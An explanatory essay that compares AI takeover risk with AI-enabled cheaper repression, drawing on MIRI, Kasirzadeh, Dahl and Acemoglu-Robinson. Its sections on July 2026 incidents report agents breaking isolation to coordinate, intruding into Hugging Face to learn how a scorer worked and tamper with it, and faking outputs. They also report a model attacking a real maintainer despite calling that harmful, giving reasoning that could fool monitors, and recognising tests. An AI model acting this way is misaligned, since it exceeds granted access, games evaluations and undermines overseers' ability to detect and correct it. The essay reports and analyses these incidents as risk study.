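# Is the main risk from advanced AI superintelligence or cheaper oppression?

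## What exactly is being compared?

Researchers and commentators who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do lasting, large-scale harm tend to give one of two explanations. The first is that AI systems will become capable enough to take power away from people. The second is that fairly ordinary AI makes it cheaper for governments to watch, sort and punish the people they rule. The evidence and remedies differ for each, so it matters which, if either, describes the larger danger.

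In one possible takeover, a company trains an AI system that outperforms the best human experts at research, planning and persuasion. Training leaves the system with a goal somewhat different from the one the company wanted, but nobody notices because the system behaves well in tests. Once in use, it acquires money and computing power, which help with almost any goal. When its developers try to switch it off, they can't. This scenario is a forecast, and no AI system has taken power this way.

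The oppression account can start from a case that has already happened. The Moscow Metro takes fares with a facial-recognition system, Sfera, which Russian police have also used to identify people who joined earlier anti-government protests and arrest them before the next planned action. Bernard (2026) recounts the case in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, drawing on Sania, Ziosi and Barez's *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of six AI systems in six countries. Software like this matches faces to a list and needs no plans or goals of its own.

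### The terms

*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, including planning, research and persuasion. Definitions vary slightly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the control of advanced AI for two decades, uses a demanding one. In MIRI's *The Problem*, a superintelligence substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic and military ones. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

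A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a new kind of harm becomes possible or much more likely. AI companies have written such thresholds into their safety policies. MIRI quotes one of Anthropic's, which concerned AI that can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely. An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. A takeover could end in human extinction, but people could also survive it and be left powerless.

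*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people mean it to have; a misaligned system pursues other goals. The definition doesn't say which people, and the risk of oppression depends on who they are. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, gives an example in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post on his blog Windows on Theory. Suppose the US tax agency replaced its staff with AI. Its leaders could then investigate large numbers of their political enemies, and an AI agent told to audit one person might have no way of knowing that the choice was political. Every agent in the example could be well aligned, so solving alignment might do little to reduce this danger, even though it would remove the usual cause of an AI takeover.

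*Oppression* means using surveillance, censorship, punishment or force to stop people from opposing those in power. Political scientists usually call this "repression". The Moscow arrests are an example of what Sania and colleagues call "anticipatory repression", which is coercion, intimidation or harassment that takes place before any opposition occurs.

*Diffusion* is the spread of good-enough AI tools to many governments, firms and individuals. It requires buyers but no advances in frontier research. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a study's estimate that 11 African governments have together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance.

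*Lock-in* occurs when a political or social order becomes so stable that later generations cannot change it. Both accounts can end in lock-in, because an AI system with permanent control would lock in its own order, and so would a dictatorship that its people could not overthrow. Amodei describes a version in which several AI-armed autocracies divide the world, none able to defeat the others and each secure against its own population.

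### Three questions in one

Asking whether the main risk is superintelligence or cheaper oppression raises three questions. Who does the harm, AI systems or the people who use them? Does the harm arrive when AI passes a threshold, or does it build up gradually? How capable does the AI have to be? Combining the answers to the first two questions gives four cases.

| | Past a threshold | By degrees |
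|---|---|---|
| **AI systems do the harm** | Sudden AI takeover: a misaligned superintelligence seizes control before anyone can respond | Gradual loss of human influence: people hand over work and decisions until institutions stop serving them |
| **People using AI do the harm** | AI-enabled coup: a small group uses AI to seize power illegitimately | Slow tightening of surveillance: police can identify and follow more opponents each year for the same money |

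Public argument usually compares a sudden takeover by AI with surveillance that people slowly tighten. These scenarios differ in both how fast the harm happens and who causes it, so people can mistake a good reason to expect slow harm for a reason to expect human culprits. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow danger in which people lose influence to AI systems without anyone seizing power. *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes sudden seizures of power by humans.

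Both answers also leave open how capable the AI must be. Gradual disempowerment supposes AI that outperforms human experts across many connected fields, although it sounds like a story about modest technology. Forethought likewise assumes systems better than top experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Tightening surveillance can begin with much less capable systems. The six that Sania and colleagues studied include a network of licence-plate cameras in the United States and police vans with facial recognition in Britain. Windows on Theory places the requirement for an obedient AI bureaucracy somewhere in between. It argues that the AI could be well short of a "Nobel laureate", and that models in early 2026 could already do much of a tax agency's work, or were close to doing so.

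Reistad generalises the point in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that the tools for stable totalitarianism require "strictly weaker AI" than extinction through misalignment does. This is plausible as a claim about when oppression can start, but less certain for the most complete forms of oppression. Amodei is most frightened by surveillance that would break into nearly any computer in the world and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who had never said so, and he expects only powerful AI to be capable of this. "AI surveillance" therefore ranges from tools that police already own to ones that may need something close to superintelligence.

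The line between sudden and gradual can also blur. Amodei raises the possibility that surveillance and propaganda alone could be enough to take over a country, with no clear moment when anyone would know it was happening.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes the contrast between sudden and gradual arrival more precise. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, writes about existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. On what she calls the *decisive* hypothesis, abrupt, large-scale events bring this about, and in the standard version a superintelligence causes those events. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

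Her account of how small harms compound comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. A minor disturbance, such as an error in one AI model, spreads along existing connections because other systems take the faulty output as their input. It then grows, either because each system adds to the error or because the effects loop back to their source and spread again. Meanwhile, society becomes less able to correct itself. Past a critical point, a shock it would once have absorbed pushes it into a different state.

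Kasirzadeh applies this to economic, political and military life together. In her political example, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with closer surveillance and control. Democratic institutions weaken as this repeats. She also imagines a "perfect storm MISTER" in 2040, which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. None of these is fatal alone. In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, and people who no longer believe anything they see cannot agree on a response. Riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

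Both hypotheses involve a threshold. The decisive hypothesis has a threshold of AI capability, while the accumulative hypothesis has a threshold of social fragility, which society may cross even if AI has not improved over the past year.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment, MISTER, and leaves the computer simulations that might support it to future work. She responds to the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by pointing out that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic damage showed. That makes a global crisis more plausible, but it does not show that the crisis would be permanent, as it must be to count as existential. Jedlička (2026), who criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in these scenarios only ever makes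 matters worse, which leaves little room for people to organise, legislatures to react or trends to reverse. The surveillance loop supports his objection, since its citizens do resist but their resistance only leads to more surveillance. Evidence is needed to tell whether real resistance speeds the loop up or slows it down.

Cheaper oppression fits the accumulative hypothesis in several respects. Surveillance and rights infringement are both part of MISTER. No single AI system has to be very capable, and no single purchase of cameras or software looks like a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh also describes how people censor themselves when they merely believe that someone may be watching, so surveillance can affect even people who aren't being watched.

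MISTER ends in disorder, with governments unable to act. The fear about cheaper oppression is nearly the opposite, that a government will act all too effectively and nobody will be able to remove it. Such lock-in could still count as existential under Kasirzadeh's definition, because it could permanently reduce humanity's potential to thrive, but it would happen without a collapse or a triggering event. The harms in MISTER also mostly combine without anyone planning the result, whereas rulers who buy surveillance often want what it does. Oppression that ends after twenty years still seriously harms the people who live under it, but a theory of existential risk has no reason to count it.

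Other writers have used "accumulative risk" more broadly, so the term may refer to quite different dangers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts concentration of power, value lock-in and mass unemployment as accumulative risks, a category that can therefore include a stable tyranny. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the term to harm that develops through people's repeated conversations with chatbots.

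### Four senses of "main"

The word "risk" is ambiguous. Kasirzadeh lists four uses: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. In the last sense, a 1% chance of losing $500,000 is a risk of $5,000. "Main" is ambiguous too, because the main risk may be the most likely, the worst, the soonest, or the one most worth working on. A one-in-ten chance of extinction might be the worst danger without being the most likely or the soonest. Which danger is most worth working on also depends on how much effort each already receives and how much good further effort would do.

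MIRI considers superintelligence the main risk in both the "most likely" and the "worst" senses. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't take aggressive action soon. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, by James O'Sullivan, who studies technology and culture at University College Cork, focuses on the present. It argues that talk of a future machine draws attention away from people whom algorithms already monitor at work or target in war. O'Sullivan could be right about today and MIRI right about the next decade. But they disagree about what regulators should look at first, and about O'Sullivan's claim that the superintelligence story serves the companies that tell it.

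Those who emphasise oppression differ in the same way. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* is about cost and how AI strengthens existing habits of rule. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, stresses timing, arguing that the technology for mass observation is already in widespread use. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is concerned with attention, arguing that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed political and economic dangers. That could be true even if superintelligence were the greater danger.

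Many people worry about both risks. Amodei treats AI systems with hostile goals and the misuse of AI to seize power as separate worries, and takes both seriously. Barak considers the danger to democracy no less catastrophic than the danger from biological weapons, and he worries in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) about power concentrating in a few entities "or the AI itself". Kasirzadeh wants central oversight of the most advanced AI and a wider network of bodies that watch for accumulating harm.

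Some disputes will remain even after people agree on what "main" means. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that the two contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The contradictions came mainly from differing forecasts and causal beliefs, and much less from definitions or values. The guests were arguing about whether AI threatens humanity at all, not whether takeover is a greater risk than oppression. But ranking those two risks requires the same kinds of judgement, about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

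## Why would a capability threshold be the main danger?

People who rank AI takeover above other dangers usually think nobody could recover from one. Voters can repeal a bad surveillance law and a company can withdraw a faulty product, but an AI system that had taken control would stop anyone from regaining it. The argument for expecting such a takeover has several steps, and a weakness in any of them weakens the whole argument.

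The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He held that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, including one that people would find pointless. He added that systems with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same things, such as continued operation and more resources. MIRI's *The Problem* applies this reasoning to the way companies now train AI, as does *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares.

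### From a goal to a takeover

The argument starts with goal-oriented AI, which MIRI defines as a system that keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has anything like desires. The chess program Stockfish is goal-oriented within the game of chess. When an opponent blocks one plan, it finds another, and nothing the opponent does will make it stop playing to win. Companies want AI that can finish long projects despite repeated setbacks. MIRI argues that this takes both the skill to get around obstacles and the tendency to keep trying, so companies that build useful AI will end up building goal-oriented AI.

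The next step in the argument is that training gives the AI the wrong goals. Engineers run a training process that adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs score well. They don't write a goal into the model, and many different goals could produce the same good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as grown rather than crafted. MIRI compares training with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants but gave people a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to nourishing food but now leads them to junk food.

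*Outer alignment* is the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe for an AI system to pursue, and *inner alignment* is the problem of getting a chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment more basic, since developers couldn't use even a perfect description of human values if they had no way to instil it.

A system with the wrong goal could be dangerous because power would be useful to it. Money, computing power and influence help with nearly any task, and a system can't finish its task if someone switches it off or replaces its goal. This is true even if the system doesn't hate people or have an instinct for survival. According to MIRI, people would be in the way because they use resources that the system could use, and because they could build a rival to it.

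The system must also be able to win. At minimum, MIRI pictures a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. It equates this with two hundred extra years of scientific progress every week, but concedes that experiments take time and that technology would not speed up as much as thinking. MIRI also rejects the hope that a superior system would keep people around as trading partners, pointing out that people had plenty of work for horses but replaced them once they had cars.

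All four of these steps have to hold, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 41% chance. MIRI is far more confident, partly because it thinks many routes lead to the same result, so ruling out one scenario would leave most of the danger.

### Why the argument needs a threshold

Suppose an AI system that runs a company's accounts begins to hide losses. An auditor notices, the company switches the system off, and the developer works out what went wrong and trains a better one. Engineers have made many technologies safer by learning from failures like this. This method stops working once a system can prevent people from switching it off. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the history of AI at this point, because people can survive their mistakes only before it. They compare the problem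 to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on Earth but can't repair after launch.

Tests before the threshold may also fail to show how a system will behave after it. A system that would never seize power and one that would seize it at the first good opportunity could behave identically while they are weak. Bostrom used "treacherous turn" for the moment when a system that had cooperated out of weakness stops cooperating. MIRI compares such tests to watching someone play a board game, when they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse great power. It concludes that developers would have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", which is why it wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

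The threshold depends on people as well as on AI. Good monitoring and computer security raise it, while giving AI systems money, weapons or control of data centres lowers it. A system could cross it without becoming more capable if people came to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would do them too much harm.

### How fast could AI cross it?

A slow approach to the threshold would give people time to notice problems and respond. The main reason to expect a fast one is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI, which is then better at building AI. The mathematician I. J. Good called the possible result an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Bostrom expressed its speed as a ratio:

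rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the work, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. Once AI does most of the work, effort grows with the AI's own ability. If effort is proportional to ability, how fast the AI then improves depends on recalcitrance.

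| As ability rises, recalcitrance... | Rate of improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion | Constant | Steady progress without an explosion |
| stays the same | Proportional to ability | Exponential growth: ability doubles in equal periods |
| falls | Rises faster than ability | Each doubling takes less time than the one before |

Nobody knows which row describes AI research. Easy discoveries may run out, and experiments need scarce chips. But MIRI points out that developers can redesign software quickly and can sometimes expand an AI's computing power tenfold just by connecting more chips.

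METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct public evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

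Its tentative guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and would have been improving them about 1.2 times as fast without AI.

The doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central figure as 1.9 on one index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks produce figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

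Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

A feedback loop would produce numbers like these, but so would a one-off gain. If AI doubles researchers' productivity only once, progress becomes twice as fast and stays at that speed, whereas an explosion requires the speed to keep rising. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers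 described "signs of life". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Many copies instead of one genius

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that a takeover would not require superintelligence. Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so he estimated that whoever trained the first roughly human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Each copy might be no smarter than a capable person, but together they would far outnumber any army. They could earn money, break into computers, and pay or deceive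 people into doing physical work. If they found somewhere to run beyond the authorities' reach, they could build up their strength.

On this view, the threshold is lower, so AI could reach it sooner. People might also not notice when it did, since no single system would look superhuman. However, the copies would have to cooperate against people while running, at least at first, on hardware that people own. The number of copies also depends on how much computing power each one uses, so there would be far fewer if each had to think at length about every action.

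### What AI agents did in July 2026

Copies of AI models did cooperate in July 2026, though on a much smaller scale and with much less to gain. OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own, on a set of cybersecurity exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, the agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. An estimated 30 to 40% of the exercises are impossible to solve that way.

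Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Both are AI safety organisations. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another discovered a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

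The agents already had a way to generate the answers to their exercises. They believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that this was out of bounds and unethical.

This strongly supports one step of the takeover argument, since even the modest goal of passing a test led agents to seek access, information and ways to tamper with records. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems want lasting control over people. Summarizing the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of their deception targeted the scorer.

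Together, the agents achieved things that the investigators doubted even a very long-running agent could have done alone. One agent coordinated the work of hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group, which is the kind of cooperation that Karnofsky's scenario requires. But the agents also fell into conflicts, and their whole project rested on the mistaken belief that OpenAI was using a scorer that read their records. They could have got full marks by just submitting the answers.

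People stopped the attack, but late. Earlier in July, heavy traffic from agents had caused an outage at OpenAI. The company paused a number of tests and replaced the system the agents were misusing, which also erased messages they had left for one another. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next evening agents were communicating again. Hundreds joined the intrusion on 11 July. Early the next morning a large share of them stopped running at once, probably because an outside process shut them down, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the rest. These agents were therefore below the threshold, because once people acted, they could end the attack by ordinary means.

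Future investigators may have a harder time. Agents had faked outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, although every example the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the quality of the company's safeguards or the later compromise of its own infrastructure.

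The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 9 bad runs out of 43 for the model. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyberattack safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

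Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as part of the exercise. To test whether this mistake explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section that told it not to attack prevented the attack in 22 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm.

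MIRI had warned that an AI system could pass an ethics test without sharing the values behind it, and the replays are a clear example. Mythos 5 was trying to complete the exercise it had been given, so the replays don't show a model pursuing a long-term goal of its own. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, better training might fix the problem.

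Their findings about the model's reasoning are more worrying for efforts to correct AI. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its target was simulated, and a monitor that reads a model's reasoning could accept these reasons as valid. After an earlier incident, Anthropic had concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed the model's behaviour because it would have accepted such reasons.

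### Would AI systems have dangerous goals?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts several steps of the argument. She observes that a system can push toward a goal in familiar situations without seizing every opportunity to advance it. An AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable would make plans and forecasts, but it wouldn't develop technology to manipulate everybody's brains. Customers may prefer systems like this, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She describes a possible future in which most demand is for systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn inputs into outputs without trying to change anything in the world.

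That future hasn't arrived. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and many ran for days. Grace's conceptual point has held up better. The agents went far beyond their assignments, but some gave up their own chance of success to help others, which is hard to reconcile with the single-minded pursuit of a fixed goal. Training on longer and harder tasks may still make AI systems more consistent, as MIRI expects.

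Grace also questions whether slightly wrong values would be catastrophic. People's values already differ, so an AI whose values were at least as close to yours as another person's might be no worse in charge than that person. AI systems trained on photographs produce convincing faces without leaving out features such as the nose, and she suggests they might learn human values just as accurately.

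The AISI replays complicate this comparison. Mythos 5 had learned enough about what people consider harmful to answer questions correctly, but it often didn't act on that knowledge. Learning human values accurately is reassuring only if the system also acts on them. Grace allows for one serious exception, a system that pretends to have the values its trainers want but whose real values could be almost anything.

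### Does intelligence bring power?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that greater intelligence leads to power. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products. Adoption depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws can change. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people gained it through technology and institutions more than through better brains. They expect organisations to make AI prove itself in minor roles before trusting it with major ones. They also think that audits, monitoring and limits on access can control AI systems even if alignment is imperfect.

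Defenders of the takeover argument reply that a system could behave well in minor roles in order to be given major ones, and that a sufficiently capable system could take access that nobody had offered. The events of 2026 partly support each side. AISI could have prevented its incident by keeping the test off the internet, which Anthropic says is now its standard practice. METR's doubling applies to tasks with clear answers, and may not extend to the messier work that institutions depend on.

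But slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection against recursive self-improvement, which requires adoption only inside AI companies. Anthropic's staff took up coding agents quickly. At Hugging Face, agents gained access that no institution had granted them. Limits on access should have prevented this, so Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly blame poor controls. It is less clear whether good controls would be enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

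### Is there a sharp line?

Some researchers accept that AI could become very powerful but expect no sudden jump. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this view measurable in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which defines a slow takeoff as one where world economic output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. People would then live with highly capable but flawed systems, and could learn from their failures, before meeting any they couldn't control. MIRI itself expects weaker AI systems to have an odd mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, which makes it hard to place the threshold at any single level of intelligence.

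Even with steady progress, AI can still cross a threshold at a particular moment, just as a slowly rising river can overflow a flood wall. The main benefit of gradual progress is that people get warnings, and there were two in July 2026. The value of these warnings depends partly on how long people have to respond. If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, an improvement that would once have taken Anthropic two years now takes one, at least on well-specified tasks.

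Researchers also have to be able to interpret warnings, and this may be getting harder. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from Anthropic, produced no attacks in the replays run by Järviniemi and colleagues. They think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test, so its good behaviour there may not show how it would behave elsewhere. They excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the replay results because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust its behaviour.

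## What does oppression cost, and how much cheaper does AI make it?

While the takeover argument depends on what AI will be able to do, the argument about oppression depends more on prices. Secret police have long known how to follow people, open their letters and recruit their neighbours, but no government could afford to do all this to everyone. If AI changes that, the questions are how much of the expense it removes and whether rulers who could oppress more cheaply would choose to.

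### When do rulers suppress opposition?

Political scientists were studying rulers' choices long before modern AI. Robert Dahl, in *Polyarchy* (1971), asked why some governments let their opponents organise and compete for office while others don't. He reasoned that a government weighs two costs. Tolerating opponents is costly because they may win and replace the government's goals with their own, and the deeper the conflict between the two sides, the more the government stands to lose. Suppressing opponents is costly too. If T is the expected cost of toleration and S the expected cost of suppression, the simplest version of the rule is:

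tolerate if S > T; suppress if S < T

According to Dahl, the further S exceeds T, the more likely a competitive political system is to emerge or endure.

If AI lowers S and leaves T unchanged, toleration becomes less likely, especially where the two costs were already close. Suppose two governments each face a suppression cost of 100. In the first country, losing an election means a few years in opposition, so T is only 20. In the second, losers expect to go to prison, so T is 80. If AI cuts the cost of suppression to 60 for both, the first government still has good reason to tolerate its opponents, but the second no longer does.

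AI could also change T. A government that can read its opponents' plans may fear them less and leave them alone, although constant surveillance would leave them little ability to oppose it. Opponents with AI tools might organise faster, which would make them more dangerous to tolerate.

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson represent the cost of repression as a number in a formal model. A rich elite rules a poorer majority that can sometimes threaten a revolution. The elite can promise to redistribute some income, hand over power by creating a democracy, or repress the majority. Promises cost the elite the least, but citizens have reason to doubt them because the elite can break them once the threat has passed. Democracy makes the promise of redistribution believable because the majority then sets the taxes.

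Repression destroys a share of income, which Acemoglu and Robinson call κ (kappa). The elite compares κ with the share of its income that it would lose by giving way:

- Where redistribution would be enough to prevent a revolution, the elite represses if κ is less than the cost of redistribution, and redistributes otherwise.
- Where only democracy would be enough, the elite represses if κ is less than the cost of democracy, and democratises otherwise.

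Suppose democracy would cost the elite 25% of its income. If repression would destroy 30%, the elite gives up power. If new technology reduces that to 20%, the elite represses, even though the citizens are as angry and numerous as before. Democracy costs the elite more when inequality is higher, so the elite of a very unequal country will accept more expensive repression.

An earlier version of the model, in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Democratization or Repression?* (1999), sorts rulers by how easily they can repress. When citizens know which sort of ruler they face, rulers who can repress at no cost concede nothing. Those who find repression possible but expensive make a limited concession, such as giving the middle class the vote, and those who can't repress at all grant full democracy. When citizens don't know, a limited concession can look like weakness and invite a revolution, so rulers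 may choose only between repression and full democracy. A modest fall in the cost of repression could then switch a ruler's choice from full democracy to repression.

Both theories imply that cheaper repression means more of it, but the cost they describe includes much more than police budgets. Acemoglu and Robinson count lost lives, destroyed property, sanctions like those South Africa faced in the 1980s, and the risk that repression fails and sets off the revolution it was meant to stop. Cheap video analysis does little to reduce any of these directly, but it would lower the cost of repression (κ) a great deal if it let a ruler arrest twenty organisers early instead of sending tanks against a crowd two months later. It could also remove the threat of revolution altogether, since citizens have to organise before they can threaten one.

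### What rulers pay for

The cost of oppression has at least six parts, and current AI affects them very unevenly.

| Part of the cost | What rulers pay for | Effect of current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Cameras, phone taps, informants | Small: phones and cheap cameras had already made it easy to collect data |
| Interpreting | Staff who read, listen, translate and connect records | Large: models do much of this for a tiny fraction of a wage |
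| Deciding | Officials who choose whom to question, punish or ignore | Moderate: software can rank people and draft the paperwork |
| Enforcing | Police, courts and prisons | Small for arrests, larger for penalties that officials can impose by computer |
| Keeping agents loyal | Pay, privileges and purges | Possibly large, if AI replaces people who might leak or refuse orders |
| Absorbing backlash | Protests, sanctions, emigration and lost investment | Unclear: a few quiet arrests may cause less anger, but watching everyone may cause more |

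The change is clearest in interpreting information. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) uses a distinction drawn by Zoe Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, between surveillance, which tracks what people do, and spying, which works out what they intend. Governments have long collected far more than they could interpret. Ball, who helped to report Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency (NSA), recalls that the agency spent billions of dollars on mass collection but, when Congress asked for results, could point only to one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. He adds that London is full of cameras but nobody watches the footage.

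Enforcement still takes people and buildings. Windows on Theory argues that this won't constrain rulers, because a government already has a monopoly on violence and needs no new hardware to use it. That is reasonable if the state wants to punish a few thousand opponents, but if it wanted to punish millions, it would soon run short of police officers and cells, however good its software.

East Germany shows how much labor close surveillance took when people had to do nearly all of it. In 1989 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of some 16.4 million, or one for every 180 people. According to Windows on Theory, about 1% of the population also served as informants. That is roughly 164,000 more people, so about one East German in 64 worked for the Stasi as staff or informants.

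At the same ratios, the United States would need about 1.9 million full-time staff and 3.4 million informants. At $100,000 each, the staff would cost about $190 billion a year, excluding any payments to informants. These ratios measure effort and are a poor guide to success, since the East German government collapsed anyway.

Informants also heard what people said at work and at home, which cameras can't do. The nearest AI equivalent is in a scenario that Ball stresses is hypothetical. In it, the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas, which build up a posting history over several months and then join the private chat groups where people organise protests.

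### The price of watching every camera

In his March 2026 essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of mass video surveillance in the United States. His estimate assumes that an AI model processes one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million security cameras. Each frame takes up 1,000 tokens, and a fairly good open-weight model costs 10 cents per million input tokens.

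A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each camera supplies 3.15 million frames, or 3.15 billion tokens. At 10 cents per million tokens, processing them costs about $315 per camera. For 100 million cameras, the total is $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

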